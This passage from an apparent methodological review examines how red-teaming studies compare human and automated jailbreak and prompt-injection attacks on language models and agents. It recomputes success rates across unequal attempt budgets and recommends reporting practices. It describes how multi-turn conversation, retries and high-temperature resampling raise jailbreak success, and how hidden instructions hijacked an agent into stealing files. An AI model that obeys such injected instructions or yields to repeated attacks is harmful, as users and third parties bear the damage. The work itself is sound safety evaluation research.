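With the money saved, a developer could run the automated methods many times. If repetitions of all six methods were independent, matching the human teams would take nine repetitions on RR, 14 on LAT and two on DERTA. Real repetitions would probably achieve less, because the methods tended to fail on the same requests. On DERTA, the methods' individual success rates would give a combined rate of 86% if their failures were independent, but the actual rate was 68.3%.

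The judging does not explain the lead either. Human reviewers checked successes on both sides, and GPT-4o had to agree with them. In the human attacks, GPT-4o rejected about 12% of reviewer-approved successes on RR, 11% on LAT and 6% on DERTA. Li and colleagues therefore describe the human success rates as conservative.

Counting attempts more carefully is unlikely to reverse the result on RR or LAT, because the gap is large, the human side had few extra trials, and the automated side already benefited from six methods. The human lead on DERTA is less secure, since a modest increase in the automated budget might have closed it.

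In a second experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues tested a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Red teamers had no time limit on any of the 43 questions and spent 240 hours, or 5.6 hours per question. They beat the combined automated methods by 25.6 percentage points, or 11 questions. The paper reports no matching increase in the automated budget, so their lead is weaker evidence of greater skill than the results on RR and LAT.

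### Conversation or human skill

The people in the main experiment also had the advantage of being able to converse with the target over several turns, while every automated method had only one. Among successful human attacks on the HarmBench requests, 92% used more than one turn. Many defenses were trained on short exchanges, so an automated method might have done much better if it could also converse.

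The human results alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. If the single-turn successes were spread evenly across the defenses, people broke about 4% of requests on RR, 6% on LAT and 7% on DERTA in one turn. The RR and LAT figures are close to the best automated method's results, and the DERTA figure is far below. But nobody asked the red teamers to succeed in one turn, so they might have broken many more requests that way if they had tried.

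A better test compares the same program with one turn and with several. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. It attributes the improvement to the attacker adapting to replies and steering the conversation gradually.

A five-turn conversation also gives the attacker five chances to succeed. If a single-turn attack has a 35% chance of success, five independent tries have an 88% chance, slightly more than the conversation achieved. Real requests differ in difficulty, so five separate tries would probably succeed less often than that, and conversation may still help. Measuring how much it helps requires giving the single-turn attacker the same number of tries.

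*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a control of this kind. It gives each multi-turn method one attempt per request, with at most five turns, and adjusts the single-turn methods to make roughly the same number of calls to the target. PAIR, one of the single-turn methods, can revise its prompt up to five times, but the target never sees the earlier versions. Any remaining difference is then better evidence that the conversation itself helps.

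### Later automated attackers

By 2026, programs could routinely hold such conversations. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attackers on 159 HarmBench requests under two sets of limits. Under the looser limits, each attacker used its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. Under the tighter limits, it could exchange up to ten messages and retry each turn at most three times, and it could not restart.

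They also varied the judge. Each attacker's own judge counted successes in one comparison, and three judges had to agree in the other. On Llama 3 8B, the model to which Li and colleagues' defenses had been added, the success rates were:

| Attacker | Larger budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Larger budget, three judges | Smaller budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITD | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
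| CoA | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| XTeaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

When every attacker had the same budget and judge, FITD dropped from first place to fourth and Crescendo rose from fourth to first. The budget made little difference to FITD, but FITD's own judge was far more lenient than the other two judges. XTeaming depended more on its budget, because much of its success came from restarting with a new strategy.

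Small differences in these results may be noise. On GPT-4o, Crescendo scored five points higher with the smaller budget than with the larger one. A smaller budget cannot by itself make an attacker more successful, so the increase must come from luck or another change in the settings.

In a separate test, the researchers applied the same retry rules to the prompt-writing methods of Crescendo and XTeaming. Crescendo's method succeeded on most requests within the first few complete runs, while XTeaming's improved more slowly but eventually caught up. A comparison after one run would therefore have favored Crescendo, but after many runs it would have found little difference.

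Li and colleagues left Crescendo out of their experiment because its code was not yet public. The newer results show that a program can have substantial success through conversation without human guidance. They do not show that Crescendo would have matched the red teamers, because *MT-JailBench* tested Llama 3 8B without the 2024 defenses.

Nasr and colleagues attacked one of those defenses, RR. It comes from a method called circuit breakers, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. Their automated attacker, which learned by trial and error, succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tested against RR, compared with 51.7% for the red teamers and 8.3% for the six older methods.

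That attacker had a large budget and more access than someone using a chat window. For each request, it ran 32 sessions with five tries each, and its score included probabilities from the target model. The 100% shows that automated attacks failed in 2024 because of the methods of the time rather than a permanent limit on programs, but it doesn't show that this attacker was more skilled than the red teamers at equal effort.

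### ARTEMIS and ten penetration testers

Penetration testing means breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compares ten professionals with several AI agents that attacked the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Gray Swan's statement that agents can outperform most professionals "at a fraction of the cost" is based on this study.

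Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, and the total score was their sum. One version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. But it was one of eight agent configurations:

| Agent configuration | Valid findings | Total score | Place among 15 ranked testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS A2, several models | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
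| ARTEMIS A1, GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 each | 0 each | Not ranked |

The professionals averaged 61.2 points, and the best scored 111.4. Lin and colleagues publish every score, so the formula for the expected best of k applies. The expected best score is 78.2 for two professionals chosen at random, which is below A2's 95.2, and 107.0 for eight, which is above it.

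The fair comparison depends on the claim. For a claim about ARTEMIS as a product, it makes sense to count its two configurations, and the better one did well. For a claim about AI agents in general, all eight agents should be counted, and the best of them did somewhat worse than the best of eight professionals probably would. The eight agents averaged 28.8, less than half the professionals' average.

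Even eight may be too few, because the paper's appendix lists findings from another run, A0, which does not appear in the ranking. It also reports that the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the professionals had worked. If A2 used that version, its result depended partly on a human competitor's experience of the same network.

Each configuration was run only once, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between A2 and A1 was luck. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The agents also used 2025 models, so the ranking is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

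### Ten hours for a person and for an agent

The study made a reasonable effort to equalize time. It gave professionals up to ten hours of active work and counted only the first ten of ARTEMIS's 16 hours. But ARTEMIS could investigate several machines at once, with an average of 2.8 assistant agents working in parallel, so its ten hours included roughly 28 hours of agent work. People could also leave automated scans running, but they could not follow several leads at once.

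Other agents used much less time. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. Someone with ten hours could have run Codex 30 times. Later runs would have repeated many of the same findings, so the total score would not have been 30 times higher, but the published 38.6 doesn't show what Codex could achieve in the time a professional had.

Some human effort also went uncounted. The winning professional did a significant amount of reconnaissance before receiving the study's computer and starting the recorded session. No other person beat A2, so first place might have changed without this head start.

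The ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities, compared with A2's nine. That comparison favors the humans because it pools the findings of ten people, just as the crowd's 100% in the prompt injection contest pooled the results of many people. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, fewer than A2, while the two most productive had 13 each.

The claim about cost combines two versions of ARTEMIS. A1 cost $18 an hour but came seventh. A2 came second, ahead of nine professionals, but cost $59 an hour, almost the same as an American penetration tester on an average salary (about $60). Ten hours of A2 cost about $590, compared with the $2,000 the study paid each professional. Neither hourly figure for ARTEMIS includes the staff who watched the agents throughout the test.

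## Recomputing comparisons in which one side had more tries

Crucible is a website where the company Dreadnode hosts AI hacking challenges. In some of them, the user has to make a language model reveal a secret it was instructed to protect. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges that target language models. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, and users who worked by hand solved 47.6%. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded.

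The two headline percentages are calculated over user-challenge pairs, so someone who tried four challenges contributes four pairs. A pair counts as solved if the user succeeded after any number of attempts, so both figures are max metrics with no limit on the budget. Adding up the users listed for each challenge gives 6,627 pairs, of which 347 (5.2%) involved some automation. The paper describes this 5.2% as the share of users who automated, but it is the share of pairs.

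### Sorting users by how much they did

Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who had used a program. They divided each user's submissions on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. They labeled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier to label less obvious cases, and the number of requests was its most important input. Finally, they had two language models read the sessions the classifier had marked as likely automated.

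The number of attempts therefore partly determined which group a user was in. Sorting people this way can create a difference in success rates even if automation has no effect. Suppose nobody uses a program and everyone has a 1% chance of success per attempt. People who stop after eight attempts solve the challenge 7.7% of the time, and people who make 472 solve it 99% of the time. If a rule labeled the second group automated, automation would appear to raise the success rate, even though the difference came entirely from the number of attempts.

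Pairs with many sessions also had more chances to end up in the automated group, because one session labeled automated was enough. If the procedure wrongly flags 1% of manual sessions, someone with 30 manual sessions on a challenge has a 26% chance of counting as automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably mislabeled some manual sessions as automated. They argue that the consistent difference in performance between the groups supports their labels, but groups sorted partly by number of sessions would probably differ in performance anyway.

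### A rate for each attempt

The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. If each user had one session per challenge and every attempt in a group had the same chance of success, p, the headline figures would imply:

- Automated: 1 − (1 − p)^472.5 = 69.5%, so p is about 0.25%.
- Manual: 1 − (1 − p)^8 = 47.6%, so p is about 7.8%.

The group that solved more challenges would then be about 30 times less likely to succeed on any one attempt. This illustrates how much a weak attacker can gain from making many attempts, but it isn't an estimate of either group's skill. The challenges varied too much in difficulty for a constant success rate to make sense. On the hardest one, brig1, users averaged 177 attempts and 4% solved it, while a 7.8% chance per attempt would have made success almost certain. People also tend to stop once they succeed, so the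 manual average of eight partly reflects quick successes. Effort was also very unequal within the averages, since one user made 37,698 attempts and the median user made 18.

The averages that the paper calls per-session are probably per pair. The 347 automated pairs at 472.5 attempts each and the 6,280 manual pairs at 8.0 each make 214,198 attempts, within 100 of the true total. The averages can't be per session, because at 472.5 attempts each, the dataset's 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for both groups.

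If so, automated pairs made 77% of the attempts and accounted for 241 of the 3,233 solved pairs. There were 4,214 successful attempts, 981 more than the number of solved pairs, because some users succeeded again on challenges they had already solved. The paper doesn't say which group made those extra successes, but the two extreme cases give limits:

| Who made the 981 extra successes | Automated success rate per attempt | Manual success rate per attempt |
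|---|---|---|
| All by automated pairs | 0.75% | 5.9% |
| All by manual pairs | 0.15% | 7.9% |

If this reading is right, manual attempts succeeded at least eight times as often as automated ones. But it is a guess about a mislabeled average, and the automated pairs include some attempts made by hand, so the published figures do not give a reliable success rate for either method.

A low success rate per attempt need not deter an attacker who uses a program to make the attempts. In one session that Mulla and colleagues describe, the attacker failed 613 times and succeeded on the next attempt, a success rate of 0.16%. They argue that a person working by hand would probably have given up after a few dozen failures.

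### Adjusting for the choice of challenges

Automated users might have solved more because they chose easier challenges. To check, an analyst can average the manual success rate across challenges, weighting each challenge by its number of automated pairs. This standardized rate estimates how manual users would have done with the automated users' mix of challenges.

The paper lists the number of users and solves for each challenge but rounds the percentages to whole numbers. Using the rounded percentages gives a standardized manual rate of 47.8%. Reconstructing whole numbers of users and solves that round to those percentages gives 48.5%. A few of the reconstructed counts could be off by one or two, but that would change the result by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The table uses the reconstructed counts to show the total and some of the challenges.

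| Challenge | Automated pairs | Manual pairs | Automated success | Manual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | 41 | 451 | 95% | 84% |
| puppeteer3 | 32 | 304 | 72% | 52% |
| puppeteer4 | 26 | 216 | 77% | 60% |
| popcorn | 22 | 4 | 50% | 0% |
| deeptweak | 16 | 17 | 56% | 0% |
| extractor | 15 | 816 | 27% | 33% |
| All 30, standardized | 347 | 6,280 | 69.5% | 48.5% |

The standardized rate is about 48% by either method, almost the same as the original 47.6%, so the mix of challenges doesn't explain the gap. Automated users did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, although about a dozen of the 30 had five or fewer automated pairs.

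Two challenges, popcorn and deeptweak, have a large influence on the result. No manual user solved either one, and together they have 38 automated pairs but only 21 manual ones. Without them, the automated rate is 71.5% and the standardized manual rate is 54.5%, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to 17. Popcorn's labels also look odd, since 22 of its 26 users counted as automated. The challenge involves database queries, which may look like a program's output even when a person types them.

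### Who keeps going

The remaining gap is between people who tried the same challenges. People who automate can usually write code, and they may care more about solving the challenge. They also try for longer. Mulla and colleagues observe that "persistence often led to eventual success", and they partly attribute automation's higher success rate to the larger number of possibilities a program can explore.

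They also expect automation to be more common on harder challenges, because a person who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program. They warn that this self-selection may exaggerate the benefits of automation on those challenges. The tendency appears to have been weak overall. By the standardized rate, manual users would have solved about 48% of the automated users' challenges, so those challenges were about as hard as the ones manual users chose.

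Self-selection can still happen within a challenge. Suppose 100 people try one. Forty solve it by hand within minutes, 50 give up, and the other 10 write programs, 7 of whom succeed. The success rate is 70% for people who used programs and 44% (40 out of 90) for people who worked by hand. The programs may be the reason for the higher rate, or the 10 may have been determined enough to succeed by hand eventually. To find out, an analyst would have to compare them with people who kept trying by hand for just as long.

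Selection may also lower the success rate of automation, because people who turn to a program after failing by hand are the ones who found the challenge difficult. Of the 347 automated pairs, 187 were hybrids with both manual and automated sessions. Their success rate was 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the 160 purely automated pairs. How hybrids are classified has little effect on the main comparison, since moving them all into the manual group would raise that group's rate only from 47.6% to 48.1%.

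The times follow a similar pattern. The median successful manual user took 1.5 minutes, and the median successful automated user took 11.6. (The paper calls this a 5.2-fold difference, but these figures give 7.7.) Some automated users persisted much longer. In the reconstructed counts, brig1 has a single automated solve, which came 313 days after that user's first attempt.

People who automated their attacks on Crucible solved more challenges, and their choice of challenges doesn't explain the difference. The data don't show how much a given person would improve by automating, or which method would solve more challenges if both had the same number of attempts.

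### Ten runs against five

Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by deciding how many tries each attacker gets. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 70 Crucible challenges. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run code, and had ten runs per challenge with up to 100 steps per run. The exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew during the study. It had three to seven runs per challenge, with an average of 5.2.

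Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 challenges at least once, compared with 34 for GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 succeeded in a larger share of its runs (36.9% to Gemini's 34.3%). Dawson and colleagues publish each model's success rate on each challenge, so we can use the success-within-k formula to estimate how many challenges the other models would have solved with five runs.

| Model | Runs per challenge | Solved at least once | Expected in five runs | Expected in one run |
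|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 43 | 40.8 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 39 | 35.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 5 | 34 | About 34 | 25.6 |
| o3-mini | 10 | 33 | 29.4 | 19.9 |

With five runs each, Gemini's lead over GPT-4.5 shrinks from five challenges to about one. Gemini solved five of its challenges only once each in ten runs, so it would have had a 50% chance of solving each of them in five runs. GPT-4.5's lead over o3-mini grows from one challenge to between four and five. Claude stays first whatever the number of runs.

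The paper's comparison of agents with people is less even. Dawson and colleagues report that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. On one of these, turtle, people who succeeded took an average of 1,296.5 hours, while the agents took between 0.3 and 18.4 minutes. But the 12 models solved turtle in only three of about 115 runs, each by a different model, and the agents' times leave out the failed runs. Across the benchmark, failed runs averaged 186 turns, compared with 19 for successful ones. The human average is equivalent to 54 days of nonstop work, so it probably includes every break between the first submission and the solution, as the times in the earlier Crucible paper do.

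### The best of 392 responses against one

The difference in tries can be much larger than two to one. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves a harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model chooses its words. They compared it with GCG, an older method that adds a string of characters to the request and refines that string using the model's gradients. They reported success rates against Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

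Chouldechova and colleagues looked at how many responses each figure was based on. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge. GCG improved its string over 500 steps, but the researchers generated only one response with the final string. The two figures measure different quantities, so they can't show which attack is better.

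If every request had the same chance of success per response, a 0.56% chance would be enough to reach 89% in 392 tries. With 392 independent responses per request, GCG's 31% could become anything from 31% to almost 100%, depending on how the successes are spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer match, taking 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way and counting a success if any of them works. The two methods would still use unequal amounts of computation, because GCG also computes gradients.

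### How retries reward variety

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of retrying. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, and added two higher temperatures. They sampled 49 responses for every request and setting, which let them compare the success rate of a single response with the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

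On the 13B model, the one-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. Most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings therefore came from combining randomness with many tries.

Randomness helps because it spreads successes over more requests, so retries succeed on more requests even if the average success rate stays the same. As the temperature rose in these experiments, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally.

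The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B model. Its one-response rate also rose more noticeably with temperature, so some settings may make a model more vulnerable even to a single try. The plain requests' one-response rate of about 20% is below GCG's 31%, but this does not show that GCG is the better attack, because the two figures come from different experiments and GCG's result with 392 tries is unknown.

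### Repeating a plain request 50 times

If retrying is so effective, a complicated attack should have to beat a plain request given the same number of tries. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), Chu, Liu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods on eight models with 160 requests. As a baseline, they sent each request once in its original form. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method, LAA, succeeded 88% of the time. LAA adds a prepared template and searches at random for an effective ending.

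Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. This reduced the gap in success rate between plain requests and the best of 17 methods from 57 percentage points to five. With 160 requests, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The two results came from different judges, however. Chouldechova and colleagues used a trained classifier and expected it to agree largely with the GPT-4 judge that produced the 88% figure, but they did not test this. On 640 responses labeled by people, Chu and colleagues found that their own judge was right 95% of the time, a simpler model-based judge 67% and a keyword judge 76%. Text generated at a temperature of 2.0 can also be incoherent, and a judge scoring 50 tries has more chances to mistake a bad response for a success.

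The budgets were not quite the same either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the 17 methods' scores as the best of about 50. According to Chu and colleagues, most of the search-based methods could revise a request up to 50 times, but the judge then evaluated only one response to the resulting prompt. Methods with a fixed prompt did no search. Some of the 17 methods would therefore probably have scored higher with 50 judged responses.

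The original study allows a better check because Generation Exploitation was one of its 17 methods. For that method, Chu and colleagues sent each plain request with 50 different settings and counted a success if any response succeeded, using the same judge as for the other methods. They tested it on the five models whose settings they could fully control. LAA was the best or joint best method on all five.

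| Target model | Plain request, one response | Plain request, best of 50 | LAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 95% | 100% |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 80% | 93% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 50% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 44% | 55% |

On Llama 2, resampling the plain requests ranked second among the 17 methods, well ahead of AutoDAN, which was third with 58%. It was also relatively fast, taking an average of 341 minutes to test all 160 requests, compared with 513 for LAA and 2,162 for GCG. Chu and colleagues caution that their times are only a rough guide.

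On Llama 3, resampling reached only 50%. That still matched or beat most of the other methods, but it was 38 points behind LAA, which clearly achieved more than 50 plain requests could. The Llama 2 result therefore does not generalize to every model and is no reason to dismiss sophisticated attacks as a group.

Many of the requests were not clearly harmful, which is another reason for caution. Six of the 16 categories, including political activities and adult content, produced about three-quarters of the baseline's successes across the eight models. But these six categories cannot account for all of the 83%, which is about 133 successes. They contain only 60 requests, so the classifier must have counted at least 73 of the 100 requests in the other categories as successes.

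Resampling at a temperature of 2.0 also requires control over the temperature, which ordinary chat windows don't usually offer. An attacker who can only type messages could still repeat a request 50 times, but only at the provider's temperature, where the responses may vary much less.

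## Reporting a comparison so that others can recompute it

Nasr and colleagues did not say whether the 50 queries on their human success curve came from one contestant or from all of them combined. Mulla and colleagues published an average "per session" that was probably an average per user and challenge. Readers have to guess what both figures mean, although the researchers could have settled it from their logs.

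### What to state alongside the results

Chouldechova and colleagues separate three kinds of claim. "Team A succeeded more often in this test" only describes the test. "Team A would succeed more often on similar scenarios" is an inference about a wider population. "Team A is the better red team" is an evaluation, which also depends on whether a success rate measures what the reader cares about. Researchers should say which claim they are making, and then:

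1. Name the question and the measure that answers it, both chosen before the test.
2. Give the number of people or automated runs on each side, in total and per scenario.
3. Define an attempt, and give the budget for each attacker on each scenario.
4. Give the stopping rule, including whether attackers continue after a success.
5. Describe what the attackers knew about the target and what they could see of each other's work.
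6. List the targets, requests and judges used to develop an automated attacker, as well as those in the final test.
7. Give the judge's error rates for each team separately.
8. Say how often each team's best exploit worked in a retest.
9. Plot a success curve for each team, with intervals that account for the choice of people and scenarios.

### An example of a full comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three red teams attack the same 40 scenarios: eight experts, a crowd of 100 people and an automated attacker. Two experts and ten crowd members attack each scenario, and the automated attacker makes five fresh runs at it. Each attempt is a new conversation. Attackers don't see each other's work, and they use their full budget of attempts even after succeeding.

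| Measure | Experts | Crowd | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person or run, on each scenario | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Total attempts | 1,600 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Scenarios broken by anyone | 24 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Most severe confirmed result, 0 to 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Per-attempt success rate, first 20 attempts | 6.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Success within 1 attempt, one person or run | 5% | 1.5% | 1% |
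| Success within 5 | 22.5% | 7% | 6% |
| Success within 20 (95% interval) | 45% (28–62%) | 22% (13–31%) | 30% (18–42%) |
| Success within 100 | Not tested | Not tested | 55% |
| Two people or runs, 20 attempts each | 60% | 33% | 37% |
| Flagged attempts that reviewers rejected | 8 of 104 | 40 of 200 | 600 of 1,500 |
| Best exploit, successes in 50 retests | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| Total cost | $22,400 | $10,000 | $23,000 |

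The crowd broke the most scenarios and the experts the fewest, but the crowd had 200 attempts at each scenario and the experts had 40. With 20 attempts each, one expert breaks about twice as many scenarios as one crowd member. The experts lead the crowd by 23 points, with an interval of 4 to 42. They lead the program by 15 points, but the interval of −4 to 34 includes zero, so this lead could be due to chance.

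The row for two people or runs gives every team 40 attempts per scenario. Computing it requires the number of people who broke each scenario. In the crowd, one person broke each of 20 scenarios, two people broke each of six, five broke each of four and nine broke each of another four. Applying the success-within-k formula to people instead of attempts gives 33%.

Cost changes the choice again. One expert costs $280 per scenario and has a 45% chance of success. Ten crowd members cost $250 and break 85% of scenarios. The program's five runs cost $125 per scenario, but its developers had already spent $18,000 building it.

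Reviewing the flagged attempts reversed the ranking. Before the review, the program had a success rate of 7.5% over all its attempts and the experts had 6.5%. The confirmed rates are 4.5% for the program and 6.0% for the experts. The table gives the program's rate for its first 20 attempts, because by its hundredth attempt it is often reusing a method that has already worked.

### The smallest useful log

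To recompute such a table, an outsider needs one row for every attempt, including the failures.

| Column | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Anonymous person or run | Resampling people, and seeing who did most of the work |
| Scenario | Paired comparisons, and a success rate for each scenario |
| Order | Success within k attempts for attackers that learn |
| Time | Hours of work, and results before and after any sharing |
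| Cost | Results at equal spending |
| Outcome | Every kind of success rate |
| Severity | The best result, and success rates under a stricter standard |

The invented comparison would produce 29,600 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. If that is too much to release, a summary with one row for each person or run on each scenario would take only 680 rows. Each row would give the number of attempts, the number of successes, the number of the first successful attempt, the highest severity and the cost. Readers could then redraw the success curves and resample people and scenarios.

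Two more columns are worth adding, one for the settings the target actually used and one for the model that actually answered. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 corrects an error in earlier cards. Gray Swan had labeled some runs "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning, but a change in the software's default had switched reasoning on.

### Sharing results without sharing attacks

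No column in the log contains the text of an attack. Researchers can describe a scenario by a code and a broad category, such as "leak of private data". They can also give identical attack texts the same random label so that readers can count distinct inputs. A plain hash of the text is riskier, because anyone who guesses a short attack can compute its hash and confirm the guess.

The log can still reveal contestants' identities. Someone who knows when a contestant was online could match clock times to a name, so it is safer to publish the time since each person started. If the log contains the same scores as a public leaderboard, someone could match those to names too. If scenario-level results would show attackers an unrepaired weakness, the developer may need to delay publishing those rows until it is fixed.

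If attempts can't be made public, an outside reviewer can read a random sample of successes and failures under a confidentiality agreement, judge them again and publish how often the new judgments match the original ones for each team.

The prompt injection contest that CAISI studied with Gray Swan and others had several levels of access to its data. The organizers gave the full data to the British and American government institutes and gave developers the attacks on their own models. They published the contest software and 95 attacks that had worked against a Qwen model but not against any closed model.

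### What Anthropic reports at one attempt and at 200

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card gives both the mean and the max for prompt injection. The tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows results for the newer and stronger of two versions of Shade, with the models' extended reasoning on. Probes, an added safeguard, check incoming material for hidden instructions.

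| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 | 12.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 | 34.1% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 | 18.2% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 | 15.8% | 35 |

The probes stopped about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5, yet Shade still broke all 40 scenarios. Whether the probes would protect a user depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets, and the card has no results for this test between one attempt and 200. If the attempts are interchangeable, the Opus 5 figures with probes are consistent with Shade breaking anywhere from 23% to 87% of scenarios within ten attempts. Reporting the number of successes on each scenario would reduce that range to a single estimate.

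The card also leaves out the number of queries Gray Swan used to train Shade. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios as the final test, which Anthropic describes as a highly permissive assumption about what attackers can do. Training has a large effect. Against Fable 5.1, the older Shade succeeded on 9.3% of attempts and broke 31 scenarios.

Anthropic explains which model answered. When a filter detects a possible cyberattack, it can pass the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the newer Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

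Budgets vary within the card. In browser tests, attackers had ten attempts at each scenario instead of 200, and they broke 10 of 110 scenarios (9%) without safeguards. The difference between that 9% and the 95% for coding therefore reflects different budgets as well as different products. The attacks differed too, since testers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models.

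Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's success rate on a benchmark built from past contests as 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. These rates come from only five successes in 7,124 runs. Even if every run were independent, the 95% interval for the per-attempt rate would be about 0.02% to 0.16%.

### OpenAI and Google

On the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had a success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, the lowest of any model from a developer other than Anthropic. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their standard blocking filters, and understands that the other models ran through public services that may or may not have had extra safeguards. The benchmark therefore compares models together with whatever safeguards they had during testing.

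OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates its robustness tests into static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. These categories don't specify how many tries the attacker gets, so a reader has to match that number before comparing any of these results with Anthropic's.

### Two measures in the Beam report

Reflection AI, which develops models whose weights anyone can download, also commissioned tests with Shade. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the two measures different names. "Attack success rate" is the share of attempts that succeeded, and "break rate" is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

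Attempts rarely succeeded on biological and chemical weapons, and Shade broke fewer than half of those scenarios. Attempts also rarely succeeded on cyberattacks, influence operations, other harmful content and prompt injection, but Shade could break most of those scenarios. Publishing only the success rate per attempt would have made the two groups of categories look similar.

Shade had up to 200 attempts per scenario, and each message counted as an attempt even when several belonged to one conversation. The report doesn't specify whether Shade stopped at its first success. If it did, a scenario where it succeeded on the tenth message would add only ten attempts to the total, while one where it never succeeded would add 200. This imbalance would lower the success rate.

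The report says that Gray Swan tested 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios, but the subject areas it lists add up to 150 tasks for each. The lists probably describe a larger pool from which Gray Swan drew the 50. A published log with scenario codes would let readers identify the scenarios used.

The human testing is much harder to evaluate, and the reported totals can't be used to compare people with Shade. Two outside companies provided 1,500 hours of red teaming, and internal testers made more than 2,000 attempts "over 96 hours", which could mean 96 hours of labor or four days. The report gives no success rates for either group. The outside testers attacked several versions of the model as training continued, and automated attackers helped with some of the internal work.

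Reflection AI checked one of its judges against people and found 91.5% agreement on 600 responses. But that judge classified refusals in a different test, so the figure can't be used to estimate errors in the Shade results.

In another test, an automated user tried ten times to get Beam to carry out each harmful task, and Beam complied in 14.5% of the conversations. The report averages the ten tries. The share of tasks on which Beam complied at least once could be anywhere from about 15% to 100%, and Reflection AI could calculate it from its existing data.

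### The government test of repeated attempts

CAISI, part of the US government, demonstrated the same point in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo benchmark. Hidden instructions told the agent to do one of five things, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

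If every case had a 57% chance of breaking on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, so the 20% that never broke must have been much harder than average or impossible. The two averages don't show how quickly the rest broke, so a reader can't tell whether five retries would have been nearly as effective as 25.

CAISI also recommends reporting results separately for each of the five tasks, because the average gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand.

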